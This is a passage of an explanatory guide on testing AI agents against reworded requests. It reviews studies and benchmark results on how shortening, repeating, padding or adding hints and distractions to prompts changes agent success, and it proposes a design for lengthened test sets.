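Different graders can give opposite scores to the same behaviour. *ClarEval* (2026) tests coding agents on deliberately vague requests, including one to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, which the benchmark counted as a success. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking, which counted as a failure. A grader that checked only the final list would have failed GPT-5 Coder, and it would have passed CodeLlama-70B if the guess was right.

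Before the runs begin, a rewording test needs a rule for how the agent's questions will be answered. The simplest option is a simulated user who has a list of what the original request contained, answers only what the agent asks, and behaves the same way for every version of the request. The simulated user in Pu and colleagues' study works much like this, and tells the agent to use its own judgment on anything other than the deleted details.

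The tester then records the agent's questions separately from success. If a sound shortened version leads to more questions than the same-length paraphrase, the terse wording has made the agent less certain, and users will notice the extra questions even if every run succeeds. If nobody is available to answer, the tester should report runs that ended in a question as a third category beside successes and failures. A reviewer can then check whether the shortened request lacked something the agent needed. If it did, the rewrite was faulty; otherwise, the agent asked for something it already had or could have found.

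### Restating the request for the agent

If terse requests cause problems, a developer could have software restate them before the agent acts. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, using *τ-bench* with GPT-4o as the agent. Their system, IRMA, supplements each customer message with a record of what the customer has said so far, a checklist of the company rules that apply, and a short list of suitable tools. It also instructs the agent to ask follow-up questions before calling a tool.

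Restating helped consistency much more than average success. On the 115 retail tasks, the average fell slightly, from 60.5% with ordinary tool calling to 58.3%, but the share of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 26.1% to 37.4%. The 50 airline tasks show which parts mattered:

| Set-up on the airline tasks | Average success | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calling | 42.4% | 20% |
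| Record of the customer's messages only | 41.6% | 16% |
| Record and rules | 42.8% | 22% |
| Full system | 45.2% | 30% |
| Full system without the instruction to ask first | 40.0% | 22% |

Repeating the customer's own words did not improve results. Results improved only when the system also supplied rules and tool names and told the agent to ask first. The tool names would count as hints in a rewording test. The ten-point gain in the last column is a difference of only five tasks out of 50. Mishra and colleagues offer some evidence that giving an agent more guidance alongside a short request helps, but almost none that restating the same content more fully helps by itself.

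## What happens when requests are lengthened

Lengthening a request can help an agent, hurt it or make no difference, depending on what the extra words contain. Adding relevant instructions raised a small model's score on a tool-use benchmark by 13 points, while repeating its existing instructions had almost no effect. In a test on science problems, adding comparisons with other scenarios lowered the scores of all seven models. Most of this evidence comes from developers' prompts, exam questions and robot commands, so it is more useful for deciding what a tester should control than for predicting how agents cope with wordy users.

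### Four kinds of added text

Extra words can repeat the request, supply harmless background, distract the agent or give it a useful instruction. Each addition in this table comes after the original 22-word Dana request and roughly doubles its length.

| Kind | Added text | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Let me repeat that:", then the whole request again | 48 |
| Harmless background | "I'm sorting out my week over a cup of coffee, and it's raining here, so this seems like a good moment to do it." | 46 |
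| Distracting material | "Last week I moved a 30-minute call with Lee to Wednesday at 2 pm, and everyone on the guest list got a notice." | 45 |
| Useful instruction | "Check Friday's events for a free slot before you choose a time, and look at the guest list before you send any notices." | 45 |

All four versions have the same 12 acceptable final states as the original. The distracting sentence mentions another person, day, time and duration, so an agent that mixes up the two calls might book 30 minutes or notify Lee. The useful instruction is a hint because it tells the agent to check two things it might otherwise skip. Greetings and fuller sentences, like those in the 47-word version, also count as harmless background.

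Whether a sentence is background or a hint depends on the calendar. "Dana and I are going over the budget" adds nothing if the entry is titled "Call with Dana", but it helps the agent find the call if the title is "Budget review".

### Repeating the request

Most language models process text from left to right, so they can use only the earlier words when processing each word. If the whole prompt appears twice, they can use the complete first copy when processing every word of the second. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this idea on seven models with exam questions, maths problems and two list-reading tasks. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so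 the gain came from the repeated content.

The largest gains were on the list-reading tasks, which the researchers designed to show the effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%.

The benefit of repetition mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Repetition then helped significantly in five of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no clear difference in 22. At the threshold used, p < 0.1, chance alone would produce about three significant results. Leviathan and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink because a model's reasoning often starts by restating the question. Many current agents reason before they act, so repetition probably helps them less, though this experiment involved no tools. The effect also varies between models. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of reasoning, repetition helped a GPT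 model that wasn't reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku.

### Repetition compared with new instructions

One experiment on tool use separates length from content. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B four versions of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) and ran each once on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

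| System prompt | Average length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, repeated once | 452 | 23.6 |
| With two added instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| With four added instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

The first added instruction tells the model to stop once a tool call has completed the request, and to ask the user when a required value is missing. The second tells it to check each tool's description before using it. The other two tell it to break complex requests into steps and to learn from error messages.

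The repeated prompt and the one with four instructions are almost the same length, but their scores differ by 14 points. Scores on this benchmark can vary by about three points between identical runs, so the 0.7-point gain from repetition could easily be chance. The gain from new instructions is much too large to be explained by that variation, and it also appears in averages over three runs (22.7 for the default prompt and 37.2 for the one with four instructions).

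Some of that gain may come from a change of format. Under the default prompt, Qwen must write tool calls as a bracketed list, with no other text. Under the full strengthened prompt, it must write them as JSON between tags and may add a closing summary. If Qwen handles the second format better, the new instructions account for less of the gain. This doesn't affect the comparison between the default prompt and its duplicate.

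Liu and colleagues varied the developer's prompt but not the user's request, so their scores don't measure how an agent handles a wordy user. A user is also unlikely to explain when to stop calling tools. Guidance doesn't always help, and the phone agents in GraceBench succeeded about as often without it. A likely reason for the difference is that an instruction helps most when it prevents a mistake the agent would otherwise make, and a model that solves fewer than a quarter of its tasks makes many mistakes.

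### Background and distraction

Very long inputs can lower a model's performance even when the extra text is harmless. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, although the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It still fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so the models could attend only to the relevant text.

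*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that masking is a poor way to isolate the effect of length. Accuracy on a retrieval task was 96% to 99% with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, but 48% to 54% when the same filler was masked. This is probably because masking leaves long gaps between positions, which don't occur in training. Visible filler can also lower accuracy. Padding with blank space reduced one model's accuracy to 36% at 4,096 tokens, but had no such effect at 2,048.

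Doubling the Dana request adds about 25 words. Harm that appears after thousands of tokens is weak evidence that a sentence about coffee and rain will make an agent fail, whichever view of masking is right. If agents do fail more often on slightly longer requests, a tester should suspect the added content before the added length.

Distracting material can do harm at much shorter lengths. De Zarzà and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Freda Shi and others in which adding irrelevant context to maths word problems made language models significantly less accurate. Researchers have since tested similar additions on agents, but usually alongside other changes. Wang and colleagues, for example, report combined results for irrelevant background and four other disturbances.

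An agent can also waste effort on irrelevant material without failing. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) tested nine models on office tasks altered to have missing, redundant or conflicting information, and they describe agents that kept opening files that looked relevant but contributed little. On the easier tasks, the changes lowered accuracy by 5 to 25 points and raised the number of tool calls by 14% to 72%. These figures combine all the changes, so it is unclear how much of the extra work came from redundant information.

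### Nineteen science problems in eight versions

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, by de Zarzà and colleagues, is the only study here that both lengthens and shortens the task itself for the same set of problems. Its 19 multi-step problems cover eight subjects, including physics, economics and statistics. Seven models attempted every problem in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with the facts reordered, expanded, contracted, set in an academic context, set in a business context, and with added contrasts to other scenarios or common mistakes.

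Several of these versions add text, and the effects differ. The academic and business settings, which are mostly harmless background, barely changed the typical score. Expansion, which adds definitions or explanations, slightly improved the results of the two Qwen3 models but substantially lowered those of DeepSeek-R1 and the two gpt-oss models. The added contrasts, which are distracting material, lowered every model's average score. The losses ranged from 0.088 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.449 for gpt-oss-120b, where the maximum score is 1. De Zarzà and colleagues include the contrasts as a stress test because this added text doesn't strictly preserve the problem's meaning.

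Shortening requests seems to have caused less trouble than lengthening them. De Zarzà and colleagues single it out as a weakness only for DeepSeek-R1, which was also sensitive to the order of the facts.

These results are only suggestive. The models had no tools, and scoring solutions by their resemblance to a reference solution can miss a wrong number or penalise a correct solution written in an unusual style. An expanded problem may also lead a model to write a longer solution, which could change the score without changing the answer.

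Each model attempted each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changes must be due to chance. The improvement for Qwen3 is particularly uncertain because it comes from a few problems with unusually large gains. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens. If that limit included the models' reasoning, a wordier problem could have used up the tokens before DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss reached an answer. Those three models had the lowest scores overall, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

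The paper's best-known claim is that larger models are less robust. Its own results support this clearly for only one of the three families that include two sizes:

| Family | Average change in score, smaller model | Average change, larger model | Nearly unchanged, smaller model | Nearly unchanged, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B and 235B) | 0.049 | 0.072 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes (70B and 405B) | 0.086 | 0.109 | 50.7% | 67.1% |
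| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 0.211 | 0.143 | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The larger Qwen3 model is less stable than the smaller one on both measures. The larger Hermes model is less stable on one measure and more stable on the other, and the paper finds no significant difference between the two Hermes models. The larger gpt-oss model is much more stable on both measures, although the paper's text describes it as less stable than the smaller one on several metrics.

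The "nearly unchanged" percentages also appear to include the original problems, because they match counts out of 152 (19 problems in eight versions each). If the run on each original problem also served as the baseline, 19 of the 152 comparisons were between a run and itself, so they always counted as nearly unchanged.

### Lengthening one part more than another

Zhao and colleagues lengthened the answer options of exam questions and left the questions themselves alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the results depended on which options they lengthened:

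| Model | Original | Correct option longer | One wrong option longer | All wrong options longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 85.6% |

Accuracy changed most for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. It scored 60.3% on the original questions, 89.0% when the correct option was lengthened and 36.3% when a wrong one was lengthened. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose more when the correct option was longer, to 70.0% when that option had fewer than 10 words and to 84.0% when it had more than 20.

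The models seem to have favoured a single option that was longer than the rest. A simple preference for long answers doesn't explain the last column, because accuracy returned to about its original level or higher when every wrong option was long. A hand check of 100 rewritten questions found only one fault, so obvious errors can't explain gains of 20 points. But the rewriting model had the correct answers and may have made the correct options more convincing in ways that reviewers missed.

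These models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and a request to an agent has no answer options to choose from. Still, the results suggest that if a rewriter adds 20 words about the ban on notifications and none about the new day, the agent's attention may be drawn to the ban. A lengthened request should therefore expand all its parts by similar amounts, or put the extra words in separate sentences.

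### A robot, an apple and a pan

Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, gave two robot systems commands of different lengths for the same job. One system, ARCHITECT, uses a language model to write a program that controls the robot. The other, π0.5, turns camera images and a command directly into movements. The original command was "Put the red apple in the pan."

| Command | Words | ARCHITECT | π0.5 |
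|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Short ("apple on pan") | 3 | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Medium | 15 | Succeeded | Failed |
| Long | 41 | Failed | Met every goal condition |

Neither system's performance declines steadily as requests get longer, which would suggest a simple effect of length. π0.5 had trouble with the medium command but not with one nearly three times as long. It also failed on two of four ordinary paraphrases of six to nine words, so phrasing is a more likely cause than length.

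Chen and colleagues describe ARCHITECT as robust to changes in the instruction, but it failed on the long command after completing 80% of the steps. This one failure is weak evidence, because the success scores are all 0 or 1, which suggests that each wording was tried only once. Elsewhere in the study, ARCHITECT attempted three similar tasks ten times each and succeeded seven, eight and ten times.

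### Longer instructions with more conditions

Some studies compare existing short and long instructions instead of lengthening them. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. Each combines a system prompt with a user's query, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Models were generally less successful on longer instructions, and above 6,000 words they almost never satisfied every constraint.

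Length may not be the cause, because longer instructions probably contain more constraints, and success also fell as the number of constraints rose. A model that satisfies each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy all of them in 77% of instructions with five constraints but only 36% of those with 20. The score would fall even if the extra words did no harm. The tasks also differ, and harder ones may need longer instructions. *mmPISA-bench*, however, found that its harder exam questions were often shorter.

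Qi and colleagues reasonably advise developers to split very long instructions into smaller tasks. But their comparison can't show what would happen if someone added 1,000 words of background to an instruction without changing its constraints. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and the best followed only 27% of the instructions perfectly.

### Building a lengthened set

A tester should write three longer versions of each request: one that only repeats it, one that adds harmless background and one that adds hints. All three should be about twice the original length, so that they differ only in content. Each addition should follow the original text, which stays unchanged so that any change in success comes from the addition and not from rewording. The lengthening prompt given earlier produces more natural requests, but they still need the same-length paraphrase as a control.

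A program can produce the repetition version without a language model. It should copy the whole request, not just one condition, and put "Let me repeat that:" between the copies, as Leviathan and colleagues did in one of their variants. Without that phrase, an agent might read two copies of "Send Dana 50 dollars" as a request for two payments.

The background version should contain no new names, dates, times or amounts. The hint version should give the same kind of help in every task, such as a reminder to check something. If some hints were reminders and others named tools, the result would be hard to interpret.

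Everything outside the request should stay the same. Liu and colleagues found that putting a conversation's entire history into one user message, instead of the usual separate messages, lowered scores by 6 to 8 points, although the information was identical. That drop is larger than the effect of changing the request itself in many rewording tests.

The tester should then report each version separately. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the original requests, 80% of the repeated ones, 76% of those with background and 86% of those with hints. If the differences are larger than the variation between reruns, background lowered the success rate by four points and hints raised it by six. The average for the three longer versions, 80.7%, would hide both changes. Because the repeated requests are just as long and did not lower the success rate, the content of the background is a more likely cause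 of the four-point loss than its length.

Testers should test distracting material separately, because its effect depends on how misleading they make it. For all the longer versions, they should record tool calls as well as success, since an agent may succeed but first look up things the user mentioned in passing.
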